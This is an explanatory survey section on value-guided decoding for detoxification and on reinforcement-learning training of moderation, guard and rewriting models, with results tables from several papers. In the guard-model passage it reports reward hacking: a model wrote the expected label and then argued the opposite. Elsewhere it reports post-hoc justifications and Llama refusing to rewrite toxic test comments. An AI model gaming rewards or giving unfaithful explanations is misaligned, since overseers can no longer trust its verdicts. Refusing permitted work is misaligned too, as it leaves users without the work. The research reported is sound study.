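Policy-gradient training requires generating and scoring new texts in every round. Q-values predict the total reward after each possible next token, and a separate network can often learn them from existing text, which avoids this repeated generation and scoring.

### The Bellman update

Q-learning estimates the Q-value of token *a* in state *s* with the Bellman update, which moves each prediction towards the prediction for the next step:

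*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the text with token *a* added, and the maximum is over all tokens *a*′ that could come next. The discount γ is 1 or slightly less. Suppose a toxic comment receives a reward of −10 at its last token and any other comment receives 0. The network learns the values of last tokens first, since their reward is immediate. The update then carries those values back one token at a time. Eventually, an early token has a low value only if every way of continuing from it produces a toxic comment.

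Taking the maximum Q-value leads to overestimates when the training data is a fixed collection of text. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but a logged comment contains only one of them at each position, so the network has to guess the values of the others. The highest of 50,000 guesses tends to be far too high. If every token had a true value of −5 and the network's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess would be about −0.8. The update would copy that figure into the target for the previous token, and the error would spread backwards through the text. A model that generates its own training text would eventually try the overrated token, get a bad score and correct the estimate, but a model trained only on logged text never gets that score.

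### Implicit language Q-learning

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILQL, a method that avoids the problem by leaving untried tokens out of the maximum. ILQL trains a network to predict both *Q*(*s*, *a*) and *V*(*s*), the value of a state before the model chooses the next token.

*V* comes from expectile regression, an asymmetric version of least squares. For each logged token, let *u* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). The training error is τ*u*² if *u* is positive and (1 − τ)*u*² if it is negative. With τ = 0.5, *V* is the average Q-value of the tokens in the data. As τ approaches 1, a *V* that is too low adds much more error than one that is too high, so *V* rises towards the highest Q-value among those tokens. Suppose half the logged comments continue an opening with a token whose Q-value is 0 and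 half with one whose Q-value is −10. Setting the slope of the error to zero gives *V* = −10(1 − τ), which is −5 for τ = 0.5, −4 for τ = 0.6 and −1 for τ = 0.9.

ILQL then trains *Q* towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), using *V* in place of the maximum. Together, the two steps approximate a Bellman update whose maximum covers only tokens that people wrote in that context. To further guard against overestimates, ILQL trains two versions of *Q* and uses the lower of their values when fitting *V*.

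Untried tokens still matter when the model writes, because it may propose a token that never appeared in a similar context and whose Q-value is wrong. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term to the training error:

−α log[exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′)],

where *a* is the logged token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the usual error for next-token prediction, with Q-values in place of the language model's outputs. It pushes up the Q-value of the logged token and pushes down the others, the highest ones most of all. Snell and colleagues set α to 0.25 for their toxicity experiment and found that the exact value mattered little.

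To generate text, ILQL combines these values with a base model that has learned to imitate the same data:

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π_base(*a* | *s*) · exp(β(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))).

The difference *Q* − *V* is the token's advantage. At β = 4, an advantage of −2 multiplies the token's weight by *e*⁻⁸, which makes it about 3,000 times smaller than it would be with an advantage of zero. Snell and colleagues analyse two toxic comments token by token, and the lowest advantage they find is −2.1. *V* is the same for every token in a given context, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and only differences in *Q* affect the choice.

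The formula resembles the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, π₀ · exp(*R*/β). However, a large β keeps the model close to its starting point in that objective but moves it further away in ILQL. ILQL's β is also a generation setting, so users can change it without retraining.

### The Reddit experiment

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on 4 million Reddit comments, using GPT-2 small. OpenAI's toxicity filter assigned a reward of −10 to toxic comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and 0 to the rest. The comparison included fine-tuning on all the comments, fine-tuning on only those with a reward of 0, and single-step value learning (ILQL with τ = 0.5). Each system replied to 1,024 posts or comments not seen in training. In a separate study, 41 people judged whether samples of the output were toxic.

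| System | Mean score | Mean score with noisy labels | Judged toxic by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 164 |
| Single-step value learning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 159 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 | 12 of 158 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 | 43 of 159 |

A mean of −3.51 implies that the filter flagged between 35% and 70% of the fine-tuned model's comments, depending on how many were only moderately toxic. For filtered fine-tuning the range is 7% to 15%, so a model trained only on comments that passed the filter still wrote some that failed it. Snell and colleagues suggest that such a model learns what to write but gets no information about what to avoid.

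The noisy-label test supports this explanation. Snell and colleagues relabelled each moderately toxic comment at random as either harmless (a reward of 0) or fully toxic (−10). Filtered fine-tuning then treated about half of these comments as good examples, and its score dropped to −1.61. The value networks still worked because they predict the average reward, which remained −5 for these comments.

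The human ratings are useful because OpenAI's filter supplied both the rewards and the automatic test scores. People ranked the systems in the same order as the filter but were more lenient, rating 27% of the fine-tuned model's comments as toxic. With a gentler setting of β = 4, ILQL produced 4 toxic comments out of 164.

### The price of a perfect score

ILQL reached 0.0 only at β = 32, where its replies had lost nearly all their variety. Snell and colleagues measured variety by entropy in nats, where *H* nats corresponds to a choice among *e*ᴴ equally likely texts.

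| System | Mean score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | 137.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 80.8 |
| ILQL, β = 4 | −0.47 | 151.5 |
| ILQL, β = 8 | −0.12 | 79.2 |
| ILQL, β = 16 | −0.01 | 15.5 |
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2.0 |

At β = 32, the model's output was as varied as a choice among about seven comments. People shown sets of five comments judged the β = 4 set more diverse than the β = 32 set in 282 of 289 comparisons. At β = 8, ILQL was about as varied as filtered fine-tuning but had a mean penalty of 0.12, compared with 0.74 for filtered fine-tuning, so its advantage doesn't depend on a collapse in variety.

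Single-step value learning also scored 0.0, so the headline result shows no benefit from planning several steps ahead. But that perfect score may not mean much, because single-step learning reached it only at β = 16 and β = 32, where its average BERTScore, a measure of similarity to real replies, was 0.14 and 0.0. Systems that wrote ordinary comments had BERTScores of around 0.8. A BERTScore of exactly zero suggests that the model wrote nothing, and an empty reply can't be toxic. At an entropy of 79 nats, interpolating between the single-step results gives a score of about −0.22, against ILQL's −0.12. ILQL's advantage is small at most, which is unsurprising because the Reddit runs used τ = 0.6, close to the 0.5 of single-step learning.

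Planning matters when the best outcome requires a choice that usually turns out badly. Single-step learning avoids such choices because it values a token by what typically followed it in the data. Snell and colleagues found a modest benefit from planning in the word game Wordle, where ILQL averaged −2.13 and single-step learning −2.23. With toxicity rewards, any harmless comment earns the maximum of 0, so a model can avoid risky openings without giving up any reward.

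### Dead ends and a cap on risky tokens

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao et al., 2023) uses Q-values to limit how likely each token can be. The reward is −1 when a finished text is toxic and 0 in every other case. Without discounting, −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is therefore the probability that the finished text will be toxic after token *a*.

The limit comes from dead-end theory, a branch of reinforcement learning concerned with states from which a bad outcome is inevitable. In text, a toxic ending is rarely inevitable, because the choice of later tokens is random and people disagree about what is toxic. Cao and colleagues therefore define a dead end as a state from which a toxic ending follows with a probability of at least *p*. Under their safety condition, a token leading to such a state must have a probability of no more than 1 − *p*.

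The rule π(*a* | *s*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*) guarantees this for every *p* at once. If a token leads to a state where the risk is at least *p*, then *Q* is at most −*p*, and 1 + *Q* is at most 1 − *p*. Nobody has to decide in advance how dangerous a dead end must be. The method, called rectification, applies this cap at each step of generation and can tighten it with a threshold ε:

cap = (1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*) − ε) / (1 − ε), or 0 if this is negative.

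| *Q* | Cap with ε = 0 | Cap with ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

With ε = 0.3, the cap lowers the probability of a token with a Q-value of −0.4 from 0.6 to 0.43, before the probabilities are rescaled. It would not change a probability of 0.2, so it mainly affects tokens to which the language model gives a high probability. The threshold also removes any token with a Q-value of −0.7 or below, however rare the token is.

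### Why rectification avoids the maximum

Cao and colleagues encountered another form of the problem with the maximum. When rewards are only 0 or −1, at least one of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens nearly always has an estimated value close to 0. The maximum would then be close to 0 after almost any text, so the network would learn that every token is safe. Even perfectly accurate values would hardly help, because almost any unfinished sentence has some harmless ending.

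They therefore train *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the token that actually came next in the data, and clip the second term to between −1 and 0. This update is called SARSA, after the state, action, reward, state and action it uses. It estimates the chance of a toxic ending if the model that produced the data keeps choosing tokens as usual, whereas Q-learning assumes the best choice at every later step. Rectification uses Q-values, but it is not strictly Q-learning.

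Suppose a model that has written a hostile opening continues with toxic text 40% of the time, but a harmless continuation is always available. Q-learning gives the opening a value of 0, and SARSA gives it −0.4. The SARSA value is more useful for a language model that won't reliably choose the harmless continuation. SARSA also keeps the guarantee, because its values are never higher than the corresponding Q-learning values and so produce a cap at least as strict. Single-step value learning in the Reddit experiment uses the same kind of estimate.

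The Q-values are poorly calibrated as probabilities. To train the network, Cao and colleagues had a language model write ten continuations of the first 11 tokens of each comment from a large forum collection, then kept only the most and least toxic. If each continuation had a 10% risk of being toxic, at least one of the ten would be toxic about 65% of the time, so toxic text would make up roughly a third of what they kept. A network trained on this selection would overstate the risk about threefold at the start of a text, making the cap stricter than the theory requires. In practice, ε needs to be tuned by experiment.

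### How well rectification works

The network that predicts Q-values is GPT-2 small. Its reward came from a classifier trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, while Perspective scored the final test. Using separate models for reward and testing is an improvement on experiments that use Perspective for both, although the classifier and Perspective share Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.

Rectification with ε = 0.4 lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 83.2% to 18.5% on the toxic prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, and from 32.3% to 6.0% on the non-toxic prompts. A much simpler method also did surprisingly well on the same test. It generates up to four complete continuations and keeps the first that a classifier scores as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualifies. On toxic prompts, this method alone lowered the probability to 32.2%, and combining it with rectification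 lowered it to 4.6%. However, the model may have to generate four continuations to deliver one, most often when the prompt is toxic.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect on fluency with GPT-2 XL, together with a harder test of 1,225 prompts that reliably draw toxic text out of language models:

| GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.1% | 16.2% | 17.5 |
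| ε = 0 | 30.8% | 11.4% | 17.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 8.7% | 17.6 |
| ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 9.6% | 18.5 |
| ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 8.3% | 21.6 |

Toxicity falls by 60% at ε = 0.1 with hardly any change in perplexity, and most of the loss in fluency occurs between ε = 0.2 and 0.3. The reported perplexities stop at 0.3, so the loss in fluency at ε = 0.4, the setting behind the 18.5% figure, is unknown.

At ε = 0.3, threats fell by only about half, while toxic text overall fell by 83%. The method that picks from four continuations did better, at 7.1%. Cao and colleagues suspect the reward model is the cause, because threats made up only 0.3% of its training comments. If the reward model misses a threat, the text gets a reward of 0 and the value network learns that the words leading up to it are safe.

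The same value network, with 117 million parameters, also steered GPT-3, which is about 1,500 times its size and shares GPT-2's vocabulary. The network had learned from text written by GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Even so, toxic continuations on the hard prompts fell from 53.8% to 4.9% at ε = 0.3.

Human raters compared rectification with self-debiasing, a method that prompts the model to be toxic and then makes the words it favours under that prompt less likely. On 150 hard prompts, raters called rectification's text less toxic 26.6% of the time and more toxic 15.3% of the time, with the rest tied. Grammar and coherence were about equal. Raters didn't compare either method with the unmodified model, so their judgments can't confirm the drop from 83.2% to 18.5%.

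### Calculating the future instead of learning it

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) estimates the same risk with a calculation instead of a learned Q-value. It trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model's output. This is a simple statistical model that moves between a fixed set of hidden states and produces a token from each. A language model has too many possible continuations to check one by one, but a hidden Markov model is simple enough to average over all of them exactly, which gives the expected toxicity after each candidate token.

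The weakness of this approach is that the simple model takes too little account of what has already been written. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* addresses it with a method called LTLA, which sets the hidden Markov model's starting state from the language model's own internal representation of the text so far. Its results for GPT-2 Large include DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts:

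| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| Plain hidden Markov model | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

Both lookahead methods beat DPO on toxicity, and also beat PPO, which scored 0.218 and 0.044 in the same comparison. Their output is also more varied, though its perplexity is higher. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the plain hidden Markov model, and LTLA's better handling of context adds little on this test. The toxicity predictor was trained on RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective scores, which the test also uses, so these methods may do less well on other kinds of text.

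Guidance that is too strong also ruins the text of newer models. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran a 2023 method called reward-augmented decoding, which favours tokens in proportion to a reward model's score for the text they would produce. On Qwen3-4B, a strength of 100 lowered the toxic rate from 0.295 to 0.054 and raised perplexity from 4.28 to 7.06. Raising the strength to 500 lowered the toxic rate only a little further, to 0.023, but raised perplexity to 47.23. Saglam and Kalogerias propose a method that doesn't need a learned scorer of partial texts. It makes small random changes to the numerical representation of the prompt, checks how each affects the toxicity of the finished reply, and moves the representation in the direction that lowers toxicity. It stops once the toxicity score falls below 0.5, which limits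 the disturbance to the text.

### Leaving safe text alone

Reweighting every token also changes replies that would have been harmless anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict *V*, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The model then samples as usual, but rejects any token that would bring *V* below a threshold *c*. *V* corresponds to 1 + *Q* in rectification, and *c* to ε, but unlike in rectification, tokens above the threshold keep their relative probabilities.

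If the predictions are exact, *c* also limits how many safe replies the filter disturbs. Suppose the unmodified model would write 1,000 replies to a prompt, 100 of them unsafe, and *c* is 0.3. Among replies whose predicted safety drops below 0.3 at some point, at least 70% must end up unsafe, or the predictions would be wrong. There are only 100 unsafe replies, so at most about 143 replies can drop that low. At most about 43 of those are safe, so the filter disturbs no more than 4.8% of the 900 safe replies. In general, if a fraction *q* of replies to a prompt is safe, the filter disturbs at most a fraction [*c*/(1 − *c*)] · [(1 − *q*)/*q*] of the safe replies. Real predictions are inexact, so Einbinder and colleagues set *c* using a separate collection of safe replies. In their tests, the actual rate of unnecessary changes stayed close to the target.

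A hard threshold should also be less sensitive to mistakes in *V*. An error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas exponential reweighting passes every error on to the probabilities. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the predictions, their filter gave safer output than exponential reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the test favoured the filter because they set the strength of the reweighting to only 0.2. Since *V* lies between 0 and 1, reweighting at that strength can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model both labelled the training data and judged the results. The experiments measured harmlessness in general, so they don't show how well the filter would work with a toxicity score.

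### When the value estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on a network that can score unfinished text, and training such a network sometimes fails. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a failed attempt with Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the learned Q-values were almost useless for predicting the reward of the finished replies. The researchers tried different learning rates and network designs, and retrained the network with another reward model. One of the designs had worked well on replies from Qwen-3-8B. The researchers suspect that Llama's replies to the training prompts differed too much from its replies to the test prompts.

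Even when training succeeds, the network's predictions may be less accurate during guidance, because it learned from text that the unguided model wrote and guidance leads the model to write different text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a limit on earlier value-guided methods and tries to correct it by refining the value estimates over several rounds. Each extra round loses some of the simplicity that makes logged data attractive.

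### Paying once or paying per token

Policy-gradient training is expensive at the start and free afterwards, while value-guided decoding adds a cost to every token:

| Method | Training | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains the language model and a value model together, with a reference model and a classifier in memory | None |
| ILQL | About twice the training time of supervised fine-tuning, with three networks in memory | A second network, as large as the first in Snell and colleagues' tests |
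| Rectification | Trains one small value network | One pass through the small network |
| LTLA | Trains a hidden Markov model and a small connecting layer | 14% more time |

Older methods of guided decoding were much slower than LTLA. Its developers report that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long as the unguided model, and that PPLM, which computes gradients at every step, takes 40 times as long.

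Whether fine-tuning or guided decoding takes less compute depends on how much text the model will generate. If PPO training takes as much compute as generating a billion tokens, LTLA's 14% overhead adds up to the same amount after about 7 billion tokens, ignoring the compute used to train LTLA. A busy chatbot would pass that point quickly, while a research model might never reach it. Guided decoding is a better fit when the base model or the objective changes often, because fine-tuning has to start again after each change. A rectification network can serve several models with the same vocabulary, and changes to its threshold take effect immediately.

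Guided decoding also leaves the original language model unchanged, so developers can switch the guidance off for a task such as quoting abuse in a court report. But anyone who has the model's weights can do the same, and then the model is as toxic as it was before.

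## How does reinforcement learning train moderators and rewriters of toxic text?

Moderation deals with text people have already written. A platform can train a model to judge whether a comment breaks its rules, or to rewrite a toxic comment to remove the insult but keep the message. Judging is easier to reward than rewriting, because human reviewers have usually given each training example a single correct label, whereas a toxic comment has many acceptable rewrites.

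### Learning to judge from a few hundred labels

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained models to apply Meta's content policies. The model receives instructions, the text of a policy and the content to review, along with details such as the account's name and recent posts. It works through the policy step by step and ends with a verdict of violation or no violation. The three tasks come from Meta's production data and are labelled only Task1, Task2 and Task3. One grading question asks about comparing two profile images, which sounds more like a check for impersonation than for abuse. The results are therefore about written policies in general, and some may not involve toxic text.

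The team used GRPO and set the KL penalty to zero, as many projects do when the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues report consistently better results without the penalty.

Expert labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training reviewers. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week and often need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

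Models trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, using 661 labeled examples for Task1 and 200 for Task3, often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples. One likely reason is that fine-tuning gives the model a single correct answer for each label, while reinforcement learning with GRPO can use the same label to grade dozens of attempts.

Those attempts take computing time. Meta's main measure is recall at 90% precision, the share of violations a model catches when its threshold is strict enough for 90% of its flags to be correct. On Task1, this was 0.17 with 8 attempts per example and 0.65 with 64, but it fell to 0.55 with 128.

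Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from making the model's answers more consistent. On Task2, reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 72% to 82%. When the fine-tuned model answered each example 32 times, at least half of its answers were right for 77% of the examples, so repeated answers alone recovered about half of the improvement.

The team also found that most of the training examples were unnecessary. They had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the examples the model always got right. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.) This result fits with how GRPO works, since it needs groups of answers that earn different rewards. A platform can measure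 disagreement before anyone labels the examples, so it could use this method to choose which ones to send to its experts.

### Why the explanations shrank

When the reward depended only on the final label, the model's explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it wrote only a nearly empty remark before its verdict. The reward gave no credit for explanations, and longer ones gave the model more chances to switch away from the right answer. The shorter output might suit a platform that needs only verdicts, but it would not suit one that has to justify its decisions to users or auditors. Accuracy also soon stopped improving.

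Shortening the explanations made them look more factual. Liu and colleagues checked them for claims that the policy didn't support, using another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model specialised for detecting such errors. The measured error rate fell during training. If 250-word explanations each make 12 checkable claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 46% of the explanations contain at least one error. If 50-word explanations make only two claims each, the figure drops to about 10%, although each claim is just as unreliable. Counting errors per claim would avoid this problem as long as the model still makes claims.

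The model increasingly ignored its instructions when it was not fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it first kept its explanations well structured, but they contained more unsupported claims because the model had learned to write plausible justifications for the label it expected to be correct. A well-structured explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

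Other teams have had mixed results with explanation length. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which trains a detector of hateful memes with GRPO, reports the same drift towards empty reasoning and counters it by penalising reasoning below a minimum length. But when Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, rewarded a moderation model for format and accuracy alone, its responses stayed at about 280 tokens. Their training included a KL penalty, which Meta's did not, and this would have discouraged sudden changes in length. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the meme detector was also trained with a KL penalty.

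### Paying for the reasoning

Meta's repaired reward is the average of four terms:

- **Accuracy:** whether the verdict matches the human label.
- **Format:** whether the reasoning and the verdict appear in the required structure.
- **Length:** whether the output falls within a target range.
- **Rubric:** how well the reasoning follows the policy, according to a language model or human annotators who check specific points.

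Because the terms are weighted equally, a wrong verdict can earn more than a correct one. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with almost no explanation earns about 0.5, while a wrong verdict with a long, orderly explanation can earn up to 0.75 if the grader gives the reasoning a high score. Unless the grader penalizes convincing reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict, the model will learn to favor style over accuracy.

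In practice, the additional terms appear to have improved accuracy. The table gives the F1 on Task1, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Plus length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Plus length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals overlap. If they are 95% intervals and the scores are independent, the margin of error on each overall gain is about 0.13, roughly as large as the gain. The similar rise in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even the best Qwen3 model had a precision of only 0.54, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. But Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 0.87 on Task1 in the experiment with disagreements. The training settings or test data must have differed, so the scores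 from the two experiments are not comparable.

### Confidence scores close to 0 or 1

A moderation team often wants a score as well as a verdict, so that it can remove the clearest violations automatically and send doubtful cases to people. The natural score is the probability that the model gives to the word for "violation" in its verdict, but this is almost always close to 0 or 1 because the model has usually already stated its conclusion in its reasoning. If hundreds of comments score 0.999, no threshold can separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones.

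Liu and colleagues' first fix is to sample several lines of reasoning for the same comment and average the scores. If four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is about 0.75, whereas a clear violation would stay near 0.99. On Task2, averaging four attempts raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05. But a single randomly sampled attempt raised it by 0.03 over the model's most probable answer, and averaging eight attempts also raised it by only 0.03, so the evidence that averaging itself helps is weak.

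A change to the output format had a much larger effect. In the new format, the model gives a first decision, answers factual questions about the content, such as whether it contains a link, and then gives a final decision. With this reflection step, recall (the share of violations caught) at 90% precision on Task3 rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

### Guard models in 2026

Guard models do a similar job for AI systems, checking users' prompts, the system's replies, or both. They usually check for abusive language along with crime, self-harm and other risks. Several teams trained such models with GRPO in 2026, and the results depended heavily on what the reward measured.

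*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard model that labels an input as harmful or harmless and explains why, so that the main model can take the explanation into account. An early version of the reward looked for matching keywords. This reward came close to its maximum within six training steps, because the model could write the expected label and then argue for the opposite. In one example, the output called a request harmless and then explained why fulfilling it would be harmful. The replacement reward gives 1 point only if a language model judges that the output contains exactly one label, that the label is correct, and that the explanation is consistent with it.

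Training with this stricter reward corrected the excessive caution that fine-tuning had caused, at the price of more missed harm:

| | Correct on harmless inputs | Correct on harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| Same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

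The full change means about 1,490 fewer errors on the test set's 5,711 harmless inputs and about 360 more on its 3,063 harmful ones. All three reinforcement learning runs used the same reward, so the choice of training examples accounts for much of the change.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to shorten a moderation model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy. The model judges the user's prompt and the AI's reply, and gets half a point for each correct verdict. It loses points for exceeding a target length only if both verdicts are right, so it can still reason at length about cases it hasn't solved. In the 7-billion-parameter version, average length fell from 280 to 177 tokens. F1 rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on prompts and from 71.8 to 72.9 on replies, compared with fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty achieved nearly the same F1, so the penalty mainly improved speed.

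In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested a reward of 0.5 for the correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.5 for the correct category of harm, with a penalty of 0.2 for a formatting error. Training with this reward raised F1 on prompts in many languages from 74.2 to 79.3 when the model explained itself before its verdict, but only from 76.3 to 76.5 when it gave the verdict first. This makes sense because an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. Alibaba needed quick verdicts and released the model without reinforcement learning.

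### Learning when to reason

Written reasoning may not be worth the extra computation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares guard models trained on the same data with and without reasoning, and finds that reasoning does not improve accuracy. A small model that outputs only a label matched a much larger reasoning model. The paper also suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

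*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. Its guard model, built at the bank Capital One, checks a text against a list of policies supplied by the user and decides for each policy whether to reason first. Reasoning made little difference to F1 on easy cases, but on hard ones it added 7 to 9 points for a small Gemma model, both before and after fine-tuning.

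To teach the model when reasoning is worthwhile, the team compares its verdict with a second verdict that it gives on the same case without reasoning:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A correct verdict earns +1.0 without reasoning but only +0.8 with unnecessary reasoning, so the model does better by skipping the reasoning on easy cases. A language model also rates the quality of the reasoning, and the rating can multiply a positive reward by 0.5 to 1.5. Excellent but unnecessary reasoning could therefore have earned 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than a correct verdict without reasoning. To prevent this, Kazemi Rad and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 whenever the model would have been right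 without reasoning. A high rating doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

Without the comparison, the Gemma model was reasoning about nearly every policy within 60 training steps. With both the comparison and the quality rating, it reasoned about 37% of policies and achieved the same F1 of about 80. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had cut the share from 22% to 0.4%. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in about 17%.

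The test policies covered different categories from the training policies but came from the same automated process, so performance on real company policies could be worse. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes an unrelated guard model with the same name that reviews the actions of AI agents. Its reward distinguishes fully correct verdicts from partly correct ones.

### Two scores for a rewrite

For rewriting, *Text Detoxification* uses the reward

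*R* = λ · NonToxic(*y*) + Sim(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the toxic original and *y* the rewrite. NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless. Sim is the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, which a separate network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar representations. The weight λ decides how much similarity the model should give up for a lower toxicity score.

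Suppose a comment insults a bus driver and complains that the bus was twenty minutes late. The table shows three possible rewrites with invented scores:

| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | *R*, λ = 0.2 | *R*, λ = 5 | *R*, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, insult included | 0.05 | 1.00 | **1.01** | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| "The bus was twenty minutes late and I'm fed up." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | **5.30** | 9.80 |
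| "I hope everyone has a nice day." | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5.10 | **10.10** |

Politely rewriting the complaint gets the highest reward when λ is between about 0.24 and 7. The best strategy is to copy the insult when λ is smaller, and to drop the complaint when λ is larger, because the classifier scores even a polite complaint as slightly toxic.

A sensible λ doesn't remove the problem entirely. At λ = 5, these three rewards average 3.88. The remark about a nice day scores well above that, so GRPO would make it more likely, even though the group contains a better rewrite. The remark would lose its advantage only once most of the other candidates were good rewrites.

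*AMEND* (2026), which selects among candidate rewrites without reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by setting minimum scores. It rejects any candidate with a similarity below 0.72 or a fluency below 0.70, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum. In the example, it would reject the remark about a nice day immediately, and the copied insult would rank lower because of its toxicity. A reward could likewise be zero for any rewrite below a minimum, but a model whose early attempts all failed would then have nothing to learn from.

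### How well the rewriters work

*Text Detoxification* first fine-tunes a model on only about 2,000 pairs of toxic comments and human rewrites, then applies reinforcement learning with GRPO. The GRPO stage needs toxic comments but no human rewrites, because the reward scores the model's own rewrites. Without the initial fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B still refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test comments after GRPO, because its safety training had taught it to avoid such text.

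The test uses a different toxicity classifier from the one used for the reward. The joint score is calculated by multiplying each text's non-toxicity, similarity and fluency scores, then averaging the results across texts.

| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| ParaDetox, an earlier system | 90.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
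| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, some fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

GRPO made far more of the rewrites harmless than full fine-tuning did. Similarity was almost the same, but fluency, which the reward didn't measure, was lower. GRPO beat ParaDetox on the joint score with λ = 5, but with λ at 1, 3 or 7 it scored between 67.2 and 67.5, slightly below ParaDetox. The model also scored higher than the human rewrites, but this doesn't prove that it writes better ones, because the similarity measure favours small edits and people often rephrase a sentence more freely.

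The results on unfamiliar data are more convincing. On two other collections of toxic comments, Llama's joint scores were 51.3 and 72.7 with GRPO, compared with 44.5 and 68.7 with full fine-tuning. The model still performed poorly on comments full of links, usernames and emoji, and on hostility expressed without openly toxic words.

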